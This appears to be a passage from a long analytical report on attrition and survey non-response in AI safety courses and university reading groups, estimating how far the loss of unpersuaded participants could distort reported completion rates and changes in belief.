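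In June 2024 BlueDot kept people in the same groups for the project phase and gave them templates and examples of good projects. The share who submitted a project rose from 36 per cent in March to 50 per cent, although attendance in the reading phase was slightly lower. BlueDot had also changed its advertising and application form, so the two intakes may have differed. But the practical changes are the most obvious explanation, and they suggest that a completion rate can rise by 14 percentage points for reasons that have little to do with whether people find the case for AI risk convincing.

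BlueDot's pandemics course of October 2023 allows a rough comparison with a subject that presumably needed less arguing for so soon after Covid. In that course, 62 per cent of participants stayed to the last reading session and 25 per cent submitted a project, both lower than in the alignment course the following March. A course can evidently lose more than a third of its participants without asking them to accept anything as contentious as the case for AI risk. The alignment course's attrition is therefore weaker evidence that it loses the people it fails to persuade, though the two courses may have lost different kinds of people.

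Jones also compared the March figures with open online courses, where completion is usually between 2 and 15 per cent for an eight-week course. That comparison is too favourable to BlueDot, because anybody can enrol on most open courses in a minute, whereas BlueDot's participants had written an application, won a place and confirmed it. His other comparison is closer, with university tutorials, where attendance is roughly 30 to 60 per cent. BlueDot did well by that standard too.

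Retention differs most consistently by subject. At Harvard and MIT, the governance groups kept 14 of 15 people, while the main introductory groups kept fewer than half. Georgia Tech found the same pattern three years later, with 85 per cent for policy groups and 50 per cent for technical ones. Its organisers now recommend starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people, because they consider five or six the best size and expect to lose the rest. A reader of the Harvard and MIT report guessed that the governance participants were mostly committed to the subject already. Selection may also have helped at Georgia Tech. In the autumn it accepted about 23 per cent of applicants to the policy groups and 39 per cent to the technical ones, but in the spring the two rates were nearly equal. The organisers did not publish attendance by term, so readers cannot check whether the policy groups' advantage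 shrank when admissions became less selective.

The Harvard and MIT organisers also reported significantly higher attrition at MIT than at Harvard, but did not give separate numbers. The combined figure of 46 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for either university.

Machine Learning Safety Scholars offered students thousands of dollars and kept 61 per cent of them, while TARA held a deposit worth about a hundred US dollars and kept 90 per cent. These results are weak evidence on whether payments or deposits work better, because the first programme required 30 to 40 hours a week online and the second met in person one day a week.

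### How much selective leaving these rates allow

These records don't include participants' beliefs, so they cannot show whether the people who left were sceptics. The retention rates still limit how far departures alone could have raised the believers' share, which can be at most their share at entry divided by overall retention, the ceiling introduced earlier.

The Harvard and MIT governance groups retained 93 per cent of their participants, which leaves little room for departures to change the share of believers. If a larger course kept people at that rate and half its intake were believers, departures alone could leave believers as anything from 46 to 54 per cent of those who finished. BlueDot's February 2023 course is at the other extreme if only the 17 per cent who submitted a project count as completers. If at least 17 per cent of the intake were believers, everyone who submitted a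 project could have been a believer from the start. Even if only 10 per cent were believers at entry, they could have made up 59 per cent of those who submitted projects, compared with at most 11 per cent of those who finished at 93 per cent retention.

Within a single course, the maximum possible share of believers among those who finish can depend on how completion is defined. In the March 2024 course, 71 per cent attended the last reading session. If half of the intake were believers, as in the earlier example, they could make up at most 70 per cent of those who stayed. But all of the 36 per cent who submitted projects could have been believers. An organiser who surveys only people with finished projects would therefore have to rule out much more selective leaving than one who surveys everybody still attending in the last week of reading.

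Survey non-response could hide even more of the people these courses failed to persuade. Only 18 people answered AIS Collab Germany's feedback survey in winter 2023, and about eight in summer 2024, so a small minority of either intake could have supplied every answer. The summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals had a much better response, with 83 replies from 168 people admitted. But if half of those admitted already took AI risk seriously, they alone could have supplied all 83.

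## What leavers, organisers and unpersuaded participants say

The fullest published account of why people leave a course comes from Machine Learning Safety Scholars, the 2022 summer programme that paid its students. Woodside tallied the reasons for the 41 departures. Some students had more than one, so the figures add up to 56.

| Recorded reason | Students | Could it conceal disbelief? |
|---|---|---|
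| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 | Only if the student gave a false or partial reason |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 | Yes, easily |
| Content harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 | Yes, if the student no longer thought it worth the effort |
| Plagiarism | 8 | Yes, since a student who thought little of the material might copy the work |
| Unspecified | 6 | Yes |
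| Never submitted the first assignment or contacted staff | 4 | Yes, though these students had seen little of the course |
| Work or school | 3 | Only if the student gave a false or partial reason |
| Confusion about what staff expected | 2 | Only if the student gave a false or partial reason |

None of the categories covers disbelief. Woodside presents the list as the reasons students gave, but staff must have sorted at least some of the departures themselves, since the plagiarists and the four who never made contact presumably didn't describe themselves that way. A student who wrote that he would rather work on climate change would probably have ended up under "wanted to spend time on other things".

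That category is the most ambiguous of the eight, because a student's opinion of AI risk would affect whether he preferred other things to the course. Twelve students gave that reason, six gave none, and four never got in touch. The four may be among the six, so the record doesn't rule out disbelief for 18 to 22 of the 41, even if every student was honest.

The evidence that the workload drove people out is stronger. Applicants had to confirm they were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many later told staff they had thought this was an exaggeration. The feedback Woodside got from leavers was much like everyone else's. Many wanted less work, and some suggested a slower track for students with other commitments. The first five weeks covered machine learning and deep learning, which Woodside thought went too fast, and the main course on safety began in week six. Students read about AI risk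 every week, but anyone who quit in week four had seen little argument about it compared with the amount of difficult programming.

The stipend may also have kept some unconvinced students in the programme. Five graduates said it was their main reason for taking part.

### Why a doubter might say she was busy

Telling the organiser of a free course that its central argument is weak is awkward, so leavers may cite lack of time instead. The organiser probably believes the argument and has worked hard to teach it, and the leaver may want to apply for something else the organiser runs. An objection also invites a reply, perhaps with another article to read, while few people would dispute that someone is short of time. Lack of time will often be one of the leaver's real reasons too.

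Being busy does not by itself distinguish the people who leave from those who stay. BlueDot Impact interviewed participants who had finished the reading phase of its June 2024 alignment course, and almost all of them were already very busy. One had arranged with a manager to spend a day a week on the course, and others listened to the readings while exercising. They often said they kept going because they felt committed to their discussion group or to BlueDot. A leaver may have had even less time or felt less committed, but would tick "too busy" on an exit form in either case.

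BlueDot also invited several people who had dropped out to an interview. None of them replied.

Interviews can reveal more than a form about why people leave. *Predicting Abandonment in Online Coding Tutorials* (Yan, Lee and Ko, 2017) describes interviews that Kinnunen and Malmi held with 18 people who had dropped out of an introductory programming course in Helsinki. The main reasons were lack of time and motivation, both of which depended partly on how difficult the course seemed. If the same is true of AI safety courses, participants who say they had no time may first have been put off by a confusing reading, a dull discussion or an unconvincing argument.

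Still, leavers may mean what they say, and asking what would have kept them is one way to check. *Factors influencing the retention of participants in online cancer screening training programs* describes a survey of people in India who had quit or refused an online course on cancer screening. Only one of the 69 respondents chose the option "not interested" as a reason, while 52 were busy at work. Asked how to improve retention, 44 suggested changing the time of the sessions, which is what people with a real scheduling problem would want. The requests for a lighter workload at Machine Learning Safety Scholars also suggest that lack of time was a real problem. But only 27 per cent of the people contacted in India responded, and health workers may be reluctant to say that cancer screening doesn't interest them.

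### What exit surveys of open online courses asked

Much larger surveys exist for open online courses. The usual end-of-course survey is nearly useless for studying students who leave. At Harvard, about 3 per cent of registrants answered it, and they tended to be the most persistent and satisfied students (Reich, 2015, *Practical Guidance from MOOC Research*). Researchers at Harvard and Stanford therefore wrote software to detect when a student had probably quit, and sent the student a survey at that point.

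In the Stanford study, by Kizilcec and Halawa (2015), 84 per cent of respondents cited a lack of time, but only 12.5 per cent of the people surveyed responded. *Effects of Automated Interventions in Programming Assignments* (2018) reports both figures. Since anywhere from none to all of the non-respondents might also have cited time, the true share of those surveyed could be anything from 10.5 to 98 per cent.

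The Harvard team, Whitehill, Williams and colleagues, published the wording of its survey in *Beyond Prediction*. They emailed students who seemed to have left a course on contract law or one on statistics, and asked them to click on one of six statements. The first was that they planned to continue. Four gave reasons for stopping: the course was not what they had expected, took too much time, was of poor quality, or had already taught them all they wanted. The other was that they were stopping now but might come back. Students could then write a comment.

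Of the 212 who said they were not continuing, 81 per cent chose the statement that they might come back. Another 8 per cent said the course was not what they had expected, between 5 and 6 per cent had learned all they wanted, 5 per cent said it took too much time, and about one person was unhappy with the quality. Reich, who worked on the study, concluded that the main reason for leaving had to do with time. Some of the written comments did mention work or health, but few people chose the statement about time. Saying they might come back doesn't explain why they left, and a student who found the course tedious could have chosen that answer to be polite. Whitehill and colleagues warned that unhappy students might have chosen not to respond.

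None of the six statements covers disagreement with the content. This was sensible for courses on contracts and statistics, where students seldom reject the conclusions, but it means these surveys could not have detected students leaving because they were unpersuaded, which is the concern with AI safety courses.

A closer comparison is a 2008 course on connectivism, the theory that knowledge is spread across networks and that learning means building and using them. Its teachers, George Siemens and Stephen Downes, were proponents of the theory, so a participant could find their case unconvincing. Harju, Leppänen and Virtanen (2018), in *Interaction and Student Dropout in Massive Open Online Courses*, give the results of a survey with 83 responses. The most common reason for not finishing was lack of time, given in 39 responses. Six other listed reasons got one to three responses each, 16 people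 chose "other reasons", and 17 left the question blank. Anyone who left because the theory seemed wrong, though, may well have been among the 33 who chose "other reasons" or gave no answer.

Harju and colleagues also describe a survey of 508 people about why they gave up on online courses in general. Some 69 per cent put it down to bad time management, which places the fault with the student rather than the course.

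An organiser who wants to know whether people left because they were unpersuaded would have to list disbelief as a possible answer and ask soon after they leave. In the contract law course, 3.7 per cent of the students who had actually left opened the prompt survey, compared with 1.0 per cent of similar leavers from earlier courses who were sent end-of-course surveys. AI safety courses are small enough that organisers could get a much better response by writing to people individually, though BlueDot's unanswered invitations suggest that this can fail too. The organisers of the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals emailed participants a drop-out form after the first week, and later thought they should have done more with it.

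### How organisers explain the losses

Organisers mostly blame practical problems. Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment were still working out why MIT had lost more people than Harvard, but suggested four possible reasons. The MIT groups had started later in the term, they had no office and met in classrooms around campus, fewer friends had joined together, and MIT students might dislike the reading-group format.

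Harju and colleagues describe a survey of 14 Stanford online courses that gives the point about friends some support. Taking a course with a friend or colleague was the only factor that made a student more likely to earn a certificate. An organiser at Stanford suggested another cause, that groups of about ten were too large. Harvard and MIT used the same curriculum, so weak arguments alone can't explain the gap between them unless MIT students were harder to persuade, which they may have been. An "aversion to the reading group format" could include an aversion to the readings.

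In the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a few discussion groups also dwindled to nothing while others thrived, although all had the same readings. The organisers planned to choose and train facilitators more carefully and to match participants better, and they noted how hard it was to reschedule meetings across time zones. A departure for any reason also makes the next one more likely, because a discussion among three people is less appealing than one among six. One person on BlueDot's June 2024 course was disappointed to see their group shrink. A single sceptic's exit could therefore lead several people who didn't dispute the argument to leave, and sceptics could likewise leave after a believer dropped out because of an exam.

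Jones suspected that the extra week of reading caused the slightly lower attendance in June 2024. Participants had rated the new session reasonably well, so the problem was probably the added length.

The Harvard and MIT organisers also thought they had taken too long to reach the technical material. Many participants said their favourite part of the course was recent work on interpretability, which studies how AI systems work internally. It came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had dropped out, so the organisers looked for ways to introduce it sooner. That may well have been a good idea, but only people who stayed for the later weeks could praise them. Those who left in week three might have liked interpretability just as much, or might have disliked it for the same reason they disliked the first three weeks.

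The advertising also didn't match the syllabus. Both groups had promoted the course mainly as a set of interesting technical problems and played down its moral importance. A student who came for the technical problems then spent several weeks on why AI might be dangerous.

One of the organisers saw an advantage in starting with several weeks on safety. In the comments below the report, someone asked how the curriculum compared with the one from Machine Learning Safety Scholars, which involves more programming. The organiser replied that any course on AI attracts people who are excited about the technology and "don't care much about the safety angle", and that starting with safety let them "self-select out before the technical material". The organiser did not want to spend resources teaching machine learning to people who would use it to make AI more powerful.

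This is direct evidence that at least one organiser regarded some early departures as useful. But it concerns interest in safety, which is different from believing that AI is dangerous. A sceptic may find the question fascinating and stay to argue about it, and a student may accept the danger but find the subject depressing. Interest and belief are probably still correlated, because few people stay interested in a danger they consider imaginary. The organiser also welcomed the chance to persuade people who would otherwise have worked on AI capabilities, so the intention was not simply to get rid of them.

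The plan to teach technical material earlier would weaken this filter. It would give students who care only about the technology a reason to stay, and some of them would presumably be unconvinced about the risk. If retention rose as a result, the students who finish might include more sceptics.

### People who stayed without being convinced

The same organiser advised the USC group to put more safety content at the start if many people were staying to the end without engaging with that content. This suggests that the organiser didn't expect everyone who was unmoved by the subject to leave on their own.

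The USC group's experience suggests that introductory courses don't lose the people they fail to persuade. Its organiser wrote that a "good chunk" of members were still not convinced that artificial general intelligence threatens human survival this century. The group had mixed readings from AGI Safety Fundamentals with material from Machine Learning Safety Scholars, and the organiser thought members preferred the Scholars material, especially the coding assignments. This gave the unconvinced members a reason to stay besides the argument about risk. The organiser planned to add more conceptual discussion of the risk, which might persuade some of them but drive others away.

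Unconvinced members were apparently the majority in the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, describe its first academic year, 2024-25, in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. They had defined AI safety broadly, to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. As a result, people focused on extinction were consistently outnumbered, and most members wanted to talk more about present-day harms. The founders later concentrated the programmes on extreme risks, but were unsure how well members received this.

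Even so, the introductory course kept a good share of its participants by the standards of other university groups. The founders did not know why, but tentatively credited the free dinners, which few clubs at the university offer. The facilitator of a separate programming course there also thought food was probably the most important factor, along with luck and a relaxed attitude to people arriving late or leaving early. Members who doubted the case for extinction could therefore keep coming for the meal, the company, and a group that officially counted their concerns as AI safety.

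A course that focused only on extinction might have lost more of the UBC members. They were unpersuaded about extinction but did think AI was causing serious harm. Someone who thinks the whole topic is hype might have left even with dinner provided.

Josh was puzzled that participants were not more alarmed. He put the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and had expected strong arguments to change many students' career plans, but the plans barely changed. Most of his explanations concern obstacles, such as competition for jobs in the field, money worries and family expectations. He also suggested that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments, and that members did not believe in the importance of AI safety strongly enough to train for it unpaid. He raised only indirectly the possibility that some had understood the arguments and thought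 they were wrong.

Jones's account of BlueDot's June 2024 course has the same gap. He wrote that a common failure was participants "failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks", and some facilitators thought the course did not make clear enough that such risks were its focus. Jones agreed and especially blamed the second session, which introduced the alignment problem and was the only one whose readings averaged 4 or below. He describes this as a teaching problem, and for many participants it probably was, since some whom BlueDot interviewed had misunderstood what the course was about and stayed because they found it interesting. But a participant who understood the argument for catastrophic risk and rejected it would have looked much the same to a facilitator.

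Several participants in those interviews thought the course spent too much time on long-term risks, which sounded like science fiction to them, and found the style of some readings "weird". An equal number thought it spent too much time on near-term risks and understated the scale of the danger. Both groups had stayed through the reading phase. If the first group's objections were driving many people out, one might expect the second group to be larger by then. But a handful of interviews can't settle this, especially since no leavers took part.

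Other people finished the course, enjoyed it and were not much affected by the argument. In *Thread*, Clifford asked people on the Effective Altruism Forum for their reflections on AGI Safety Fundamentals. One respondent had hoped for more on whether AI really was a threat to human survival. The course covered little of this, "so it didn't change my mind much", but the respondent still found it worth the time because it taught them about the field. Another wanted more counterarguments. Woodside came to a similar view about Machine Learning Safety Scholars, and said that if he ran it again he would include the objections of Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts.

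These comments suggest a different way a course can keep people it fails to persuade. AGI Safety Fundamentals spent much of its time on proposed solutions, which a person can study with interest while remaining unsure that the problem is real. A curriculum that included a stronger case for the danger, and the best objections to that case, would make more participants decide whether they believed it. It might persuade more people but also drive more away.

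Participants in the summer 2021 round also had criticisms. Some found the readings abstract or philosophical. One complained that parts of the governance material seemed to repeat intuitions and open questions instead of conveying knowledge. Another concluded that the AI safety community was too insular and needed to talk to other disciplines, and a third became more certain that a career in the field was not for them. The few who were less worried about AI by the end generally said that they understood the subject better and had come to appreciate how much researchers disagreed. The organisers selected the published comments to show a range of views, so we can't tell from them how common such views were. But some people with serious reservations did stay long enough to fill in the final form.

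Participants can stay on a course without saying what they really think. A Finnish data scientist took AGI Safety Fundamentals because she could not understand why so many people in effective altruism were worried about AI. She asked for a discussion group with at least one other person from industry, but did not get one. She said little in the first meetings and more as the weeks went by, and her friends began to respond better to her views. An observer would have thought the course was working, but after each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She realised that she had been acting like someone who would fit in, using the right jargon and talking about AI safety as something "we" should work on. Only the views she expressed in that role were changing, and she came away from the course still without a settled opinion of her own.

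After she published an account of this, the curriculum's designer replied sympathetically and rewrote a passage she had criticised for describing an AI system as deceiving its developers. He could make that change only because she had finally said what she thought. Going by what she said in the meetings, her facilitator might easily have thought she was persuaded.

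## Who drops out, by recruitment route and background

Application forms record how people heard about a course and what they do for a living, before the course can affect their views. Unlike exit surveys, they also cover people who leave without giving a reason. If sceptics drop out more often, and some recruitment routes bring in more sceptics, drop-out rates should differ by route.

Jones compared recruitment routes for BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course to learn where to find good participants. His figures come closest to a published test of whether prior interest in AI safety keeps people on a course.

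| Route | Applicants accepted | Participants who dropped out | Missed at most one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn adverts | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 9% | 45% |
| Web search | Not published | 7% | Not published |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | Not published | Not published |
| LessWrong | 63% | Not published | Not published |
| All routes | Not published | 17% | 30% |

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel whose cartoons include several about the dangers of AI, and 80,000 Hours is a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism.

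Some of the differences in dropout between recruitment routes fit the suspicion that courses lose sceptics. People who came through an advert, who had probably thought least about AI risk, dropped out at about twice the average rate, while people who came from a channel that warns about AI dropped out at about half the average rate.

Very few people came through the adverts, though. Jones does not say how many, but 33 per cent could mean three people out of nine. If everyone on the course had a 17 per cent chance of dropping out, at least three of nine would do so about 19 per cent of the time. Luck would be a much poorer explanation for ten dropouts out of 30, because at least that many would drop out only about 2 per cent of the time.

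Jones gives no drop-out rates for participants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, which would be the most useful because these people were the most likely to agree with the argument already. If agreement keeps people on the course, they should have dropped out least. But Jones calls the 7 per cent rate for web search the lowest. If he compared all the routes, participants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours dropped out at least as often as people who found the course through a search engine, which is mild evidence against the idea that agreement keeps people on the course.

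### What a recruitment route measures

How people find a course is weak evidence of what they believe. Somebody who searches for an AI safety course has already decided to take one, and has probably compared several. One participant told BlueDot that they had read the curriculum and most of the website, then searched for BlueDot's name and found a Reddit thread about it. People who do that much research are unlikely to be surprised by the workload or the subject. The 7 per cent figure is consistent with their already agreeing that AI is dangerous, or with their being motivated doubters who want to see the strongest argument that it is.

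LinkedIn adverts reach people in particular occupations who were not looking for a course. BlueDot Impact aimed the adverts for its June 2024 round mainly at working professionals with a computing background. If the March adverts reached similar people, a high drop-out rate might be due to their jobs or casual interest as much as to their opinion of the argument.

The recruitment route is also uncertain, because BlueDot relies on what applicants remember. Jones (2024), in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, surveyed 125 people who had given only "LinkedIn" as their source. Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen somebody's post, 15 had seen an advert, and most of the rest had found the course some other way or couldn't remember. A post may come from a friend who works in AI safety, so "LinkedIn" can mean either a personal recommendation or an advert shown to a stranger.

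The kind of person a route brings in also varies from round to round. BlueDot replaced its adverts for June 2024, and Jones reports that each LinkedIn application then cost about £76 and each accepted applicant about £228. So BlueDot must have accepted about a third of LinkedIn applicants, up from 14 per cent three months earlier. Jones published no drop-out rates by route for that round.

### How much admission removes

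Of every 100 people who applied to BlueDot's March course through a LinkedIn advert, 86 were not admitted, about five were admitted but dropped out, and about nine stayed.

BlueDot did not score applicants on where they had heard of the course. But Jones thought it accepted so many from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours partly because those applicants were more likely to share its "framing of working on AI safety" and to have thought about what they could contribute. An applicant who doubts that AI is dangerous will struggle to describe a convincing plan for making it safer. BlueDot Impact's 2026 guidance tells people to ask themselves whether they will act on the course within six months, which would be at least as difficult for her.

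Admission changes the mix of LinkedIn and LessWrong recruits more than dropping out could. If 100 people applied through LinkedIn adverts and 100 through LessWrong, BlueDot would admit 14 of the first group and 63 of the second, or 4.5 LessWrong readers for each person from LinkedIn. About nine of the 14 would then stay. Even if all 63 LessWrong readers stayed, the ratio would rise only to about 6.7, so dropping out would multiply it by at most 1.5, compared with 4.5 for admission.

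This comparison has two weaknesses. BlueDot also rejects people for vague or careless applications, so many of the 86 may have fully agreed about the risk. The drop-out rate also excludes the many participants who had stopped coming by the end of the course without withdrawing. If they came disproportionately from LinkedIn, attrition did more to filter participants than these figures suggest.

The balance between people lost at admission and people who drop out later is very different in other courses. The table shows the outcomes per 100 applicants to each course, using the course's own measure of who stayed. Some rows add up to 99 because of rounding.

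| Course | Not admitted | Admitted but lost | Stayed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, March 2024, LinkedIn adverts | 86 | 5 | 9 | Jones |
| BlueDot, March 2024, Rational Animations | 85 | 1 | 14 | Jones |
| Machine Learning Safety Scholars, 2022 | 77 | 9 | 14 | Woodside |
| Georgia Tech policy groups, 2025-26 | 64 | 5 | 30 | Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative |
| Georgia Tech technical groups, 2025-26 | 47 | 26 | 26 | Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative |
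| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 1 | 53 | 46 | AIS Collab Germany |

AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of its 83 applicants, so nearly all its losses came after admission. A course like this is the best place to look for selective attrition, because the organisers have not already screened out the people most likely to be unpersuaded. However, AIS Collab Germany did not break down its completions by background or by how people had heard of the course. It recommended better screening in future, which would move some of the losses from the course to the application stage.

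None of these organisers published applicants' beliefs. The closest substitute is MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, which covers applicants to a research fellowship for people further along. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS asked them to rank a list of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference order. Mentors shortlisted 3.8 per cent of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1 per cent in the highest. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted shortlisting.

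An applicant's ranking of the risks was associated with a fourfold difference in her chances of getting in, before the fellowship had taught her anything. This doesn't show that MATS rejected people for disagreeing. A well-read sceptic could guess the expected order, and an applicant who got it wrong may have known little about the field and been weak in other ways. Most of the difference also arose before mentors reviewed anyone, because low scorers less often reached the final stage.

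Organisers could learn more about this filter by following up the applicants they reject. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programmes, including BlueDot and MATS, and found that none had published such a follow-up. She quotes Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's alignment course, saying that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". He was discussing how to measure career effects, but his remark also suggests that few indifferent people enrol.

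### Keen applicants and busy ones

BlueDot rates each application from "strong no" to "strong yes". In March 2024, 28 per cent of "strong yes" participants missed at most one session, against 30 per cent of everyone else, which suggests that commitment to AI safety did not keep people coming. The "strong yes" participants were also barely more likely to submit a high-quality project (14 per cent against 12), although facilitators recommended them about twice as often.

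Interviews suggested to Jones that the top-rated participants were often keener to learn and to enter the field, but that this was offset because many had senior jobs or a lot of other commitments. Some saw no need to do a project because they were already doing similar work. An organiser who counted only people with projects as completers would class them as dropouts, even though the argument had evidently persuaded them.

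The attendance measure is imperfect too. Jones did not count sessions after a person dropped out as absences, so somebody who left after two weeks could in principle be counted as having missed "at most one session". The comparison also includes only people who had been admitted. This excludes the people with the least interest in AI safety, which makes any effect of interest on attendance harder to detect.

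Career stage made more difference to attendance than the application rating. Professionals attended more sessions than undergraduates, and high school students attended the fewest. On average, the high school students attended 4.5 sessions and missed 3.4 scheduled ones, nearly twice as many as the professionals missed, although BlueDot was very selective in admitting them and tried to choose committed students. Jones suggests that professionals have steadier schedules and more practice at keeping commitments, and that those who sign up for an online course may be unusually serious.

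BlueDot's attendance records suggest that engineers dropped out less than undergraduates, even though being busier could have made them more likely to leave. If engineers are also more sceptical, the course was keeping sceptics and losing undergraduates who agreed with it. This is a guess, because Jones does not report beliefs by career stage.

Courses for young people can also be well attended. Leaf, which runs online courses for teenagers on subjects beyond AI safety, reported that 87 per cent of the 368 people on its winter 2026 courses earned a certificate. Leaf had chosen them from 3,901 applicants, and most of their families paid something.

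At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv also found graduate students "less flaky" than undergraduates. The following autumn, the technical groups accepted 27 per cent of undergraduate applicants and 48 per cent of everyone else. The policy groups kept 85 per cent of their members, while the technical groups kept only 50 per cent. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative did not publish attendance by career stage, but undergraduates made up 33 per cent of the people accepted for policy groups and 44 per cent of those accepted for technical groups. Even if every undergraduate had left and everyone else had stayed, that difference would produce a retention gap of only 12 percentage points, not 35. Meeting in person doesn't explain the gap either, since most policy participants met online and most technical participants did not. Interest in the subject or the difficulty of the technical material could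 explain it.

Newer breakdowns by recruitment route are hard to find. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists advice for applicants and write-ups of participants' projects, but no analysis of who dropped out.

### The Machine Learning Safety Scholars regression

For the 2022 summer programme, Woodside used a regression to test whether facts known about students at the start predicted who would drop out. The regression estimated how each factor was related to dropping out while holding the others constant. The factors included earlier courses in machine learning and mathematics, whether the student lived in the United States, and whether she had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group.

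Woodside found no significant relationship between having completed a reading group and dropping out. Of the factors studied, this one comes closest to measuring belief. People who had completed a reading group had heard the main arguments and still signed up for a summer of them, so they were probably sympathetic. They had also shown that they finish courses, which is another reason to expect them to stay.

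With only 104 students, he could easily have missed a difference in dropout rates. Among the graduates, 29 per cent had completed such a group. If the same was true of the whole intake, about 30 students had done so and 74 had not. Suppose 10 of the 30 (33 per cent) and 31 of the 74 (42 per cent) dropped out. A gap of that size could matter to an organiser, but chance alone would often produce it in groups this small, so the test would probably not have detected it. The intake was also fairly uniform. About 90 per cent of graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, which left few complete newcomers for comparison.

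Being a woman was the only factor that predicted dropping out, with an odds ratio of 5.5. Woodside doesn't publish the raw counts, but his percentages imply that about 18 of 30 women left (60 per cent), against about 23 of the other 74 students (31 per cent), so women were about twice as likely to leave. The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds, which are the number of people who leave for each one who stays. On these counts the odds were 1.5 for women and 0.45 for the others, a ratio of about 3.3. The regression's 5.5 is higher because it also adjusts for the other factors.

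Woodside gives an 80 per cent confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. The wider 95 per cent interval that researchers more often report would be very roughly 1.7 to 18. Both intervals exclude 1, the odds ratio that would mean no difference, so the finding is probably not just luck, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Staff also had to judge the students' gender themselves, because they had no self-reported data for those who left.

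Nothing in the recorded reasons for leaving suggests that women were harder to persuade. About 20 per cent of women left for personal, family or health reasons, compared with 9 per cent of men, and 17 per cent of women left after plagiarising, compared with 5 per cent of men. Woodside thought he should have offered extensions more actively and followed up sooner with students who fell behind, especially women. He found no significant difference between the shares of male and female graduates who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent. If the same was true of the students who left, losing more women would not have changed the average belief among graduates.

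## Belief surveys at the start and end of courses

Missing respondents can distort a belief survey's results in different ways, depending on whom the organiser asks and when. Three courses have published enough figures to work out how large the distortion could be. The summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals asked participants at the end to recall how their views had changed. Machine Learning Safety Scholars required its graduates to answer a survey before it paid them. The group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) asked the same question at the first and last meetings, but did not record who gave which answer.

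### Asking people what they used to think

In 2021, 83 people told the organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals how the course had affected their view of the risk from AI. Of these, 42 per cent (about 35 people) were more concerned than before, 49 per cent had not changed their view, 5 per cent (about four people) were less concerned and 4 per cent were unsure.

The organisers had admitted 168 people, however, so 85 answers are missing. The share of the intake that became more concerned could therefore be anywhere from 21 per cent (35 of 168), if none of the missing 85 did, to 71 per cent (120 of 168), if all of them did. By the same method, the share that became less concerned is between 2 and 53 per cent. The top of that range is hard to believe, because hardly any respondents became less concerned and it requires every missing person to have done so. But the number who became less concerned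 would equal the number who became more concerned if 31 of the 85 had become less concerned and none more, which is easier to imagine if many of them left because they found the readings weak.

Attrition explains only part of the gap. About 120 people attended at least three quarters of the discussions, so at least 37 regular attenders did not fill in the form. These people had heard most of the arguments, and there is no particular reason to think they were hostile to what they heard. If all 83 respondents were regular attenders, between 29 and 60 per cent of regular attenders became more concerned, depending on how many of the non-respondents did.

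The question also asked only about change, so the 49 per cent who reported none could include both people who already thought AI was likely to kill everyone and people who still thought the idea was silly. The reasons people gave for being more concerned suggest that many had started out worried. They had learned of more ways in which AI could go wrong, saw few workable plans for preventing it, or had realised how few people were working on the problem. That last reason would concern only someone who thought the problem needed work.

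On the same form, participants estimated how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose from 57.5 to 68 per cent. If the 85 people who did not reply had not changed their plans, the average gain across the intake would be about 5 percentage points instead of 10.5. The average gain would be zero if those 85 people had become about 10 points less likely, on average, to pursue such a career.

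The organisers had a good reason for relying on memory. Applicants might exaggerate their interest in a safety career to get a place, and an inflated starting figure would make the course look less effective than it was. But participants can also misremember. Someone who has spent more than 30 hours on a course may assume it must have changed her, and guess a lower starting figure to match. She might also forget that she ever thought differently, which would hide a real change. An organiser who asked for the starting figure both on the application form and at the end of the course could at least see how far the two answers differed.

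Facilitators' opinions provide a rough check on the final figure. The 15 of 28 facilitators who filled in their own form thought that, on average, 1.5 people in each group of about five were at least 80 per cent likely to pursue a safety career, or about three in ten. If participants' own final estimates followed a bell curve, about three in ten participants would also be at 80 per cent or above. The agreement is reassuring, though facilitators had to judge people's plans largely from what they said in meetings.

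These career answers are also the only published figures from an introductory course that show how the spread of answers changed. The standard deviation fell by about 13 per cent, from 25.7 to 22.3 percentage points. Dropouts can't explain the fall, because the same people gave both sets of answers. The scale's upper limit may explain it, since a person who starts at 95 per cent can't rise by 10 points. If everybody had moved a quarter of the way towards 100 per cent, the average would have risen by about as much as it did and the standard deviation would have fallen further, to about 19 points. A course's graduates can therefore end up more alike than they began even if no dissenters leave. But these answers are about career plans and were partly reconstructed from memory, and a person's plans can stay the same while her view of the danger changes a good deal.

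### A perfect response rate from the people who were left

Woodside got an answer from every graduate of Machine Learning Safety Scholars. The survey was anonymous, but to receive their final stipend, students had to confirm on a second, signed form that they had completed it. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important.

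The 100 per cent response rate covers only graduates, because the 41 people who had dropped out never got the form. A programme could drive away 90 of its 100 students and still get answers from all of the remaining ten. Woodside had answers from 61 per cent of the students who started, compared with 49 per cent of those admitted to AGI Safety Fundamentals.

| Course and answer | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of the intake | Highest possible share of the intake |
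|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals: more concerned about AI risk | 42% | 21% | 71% |
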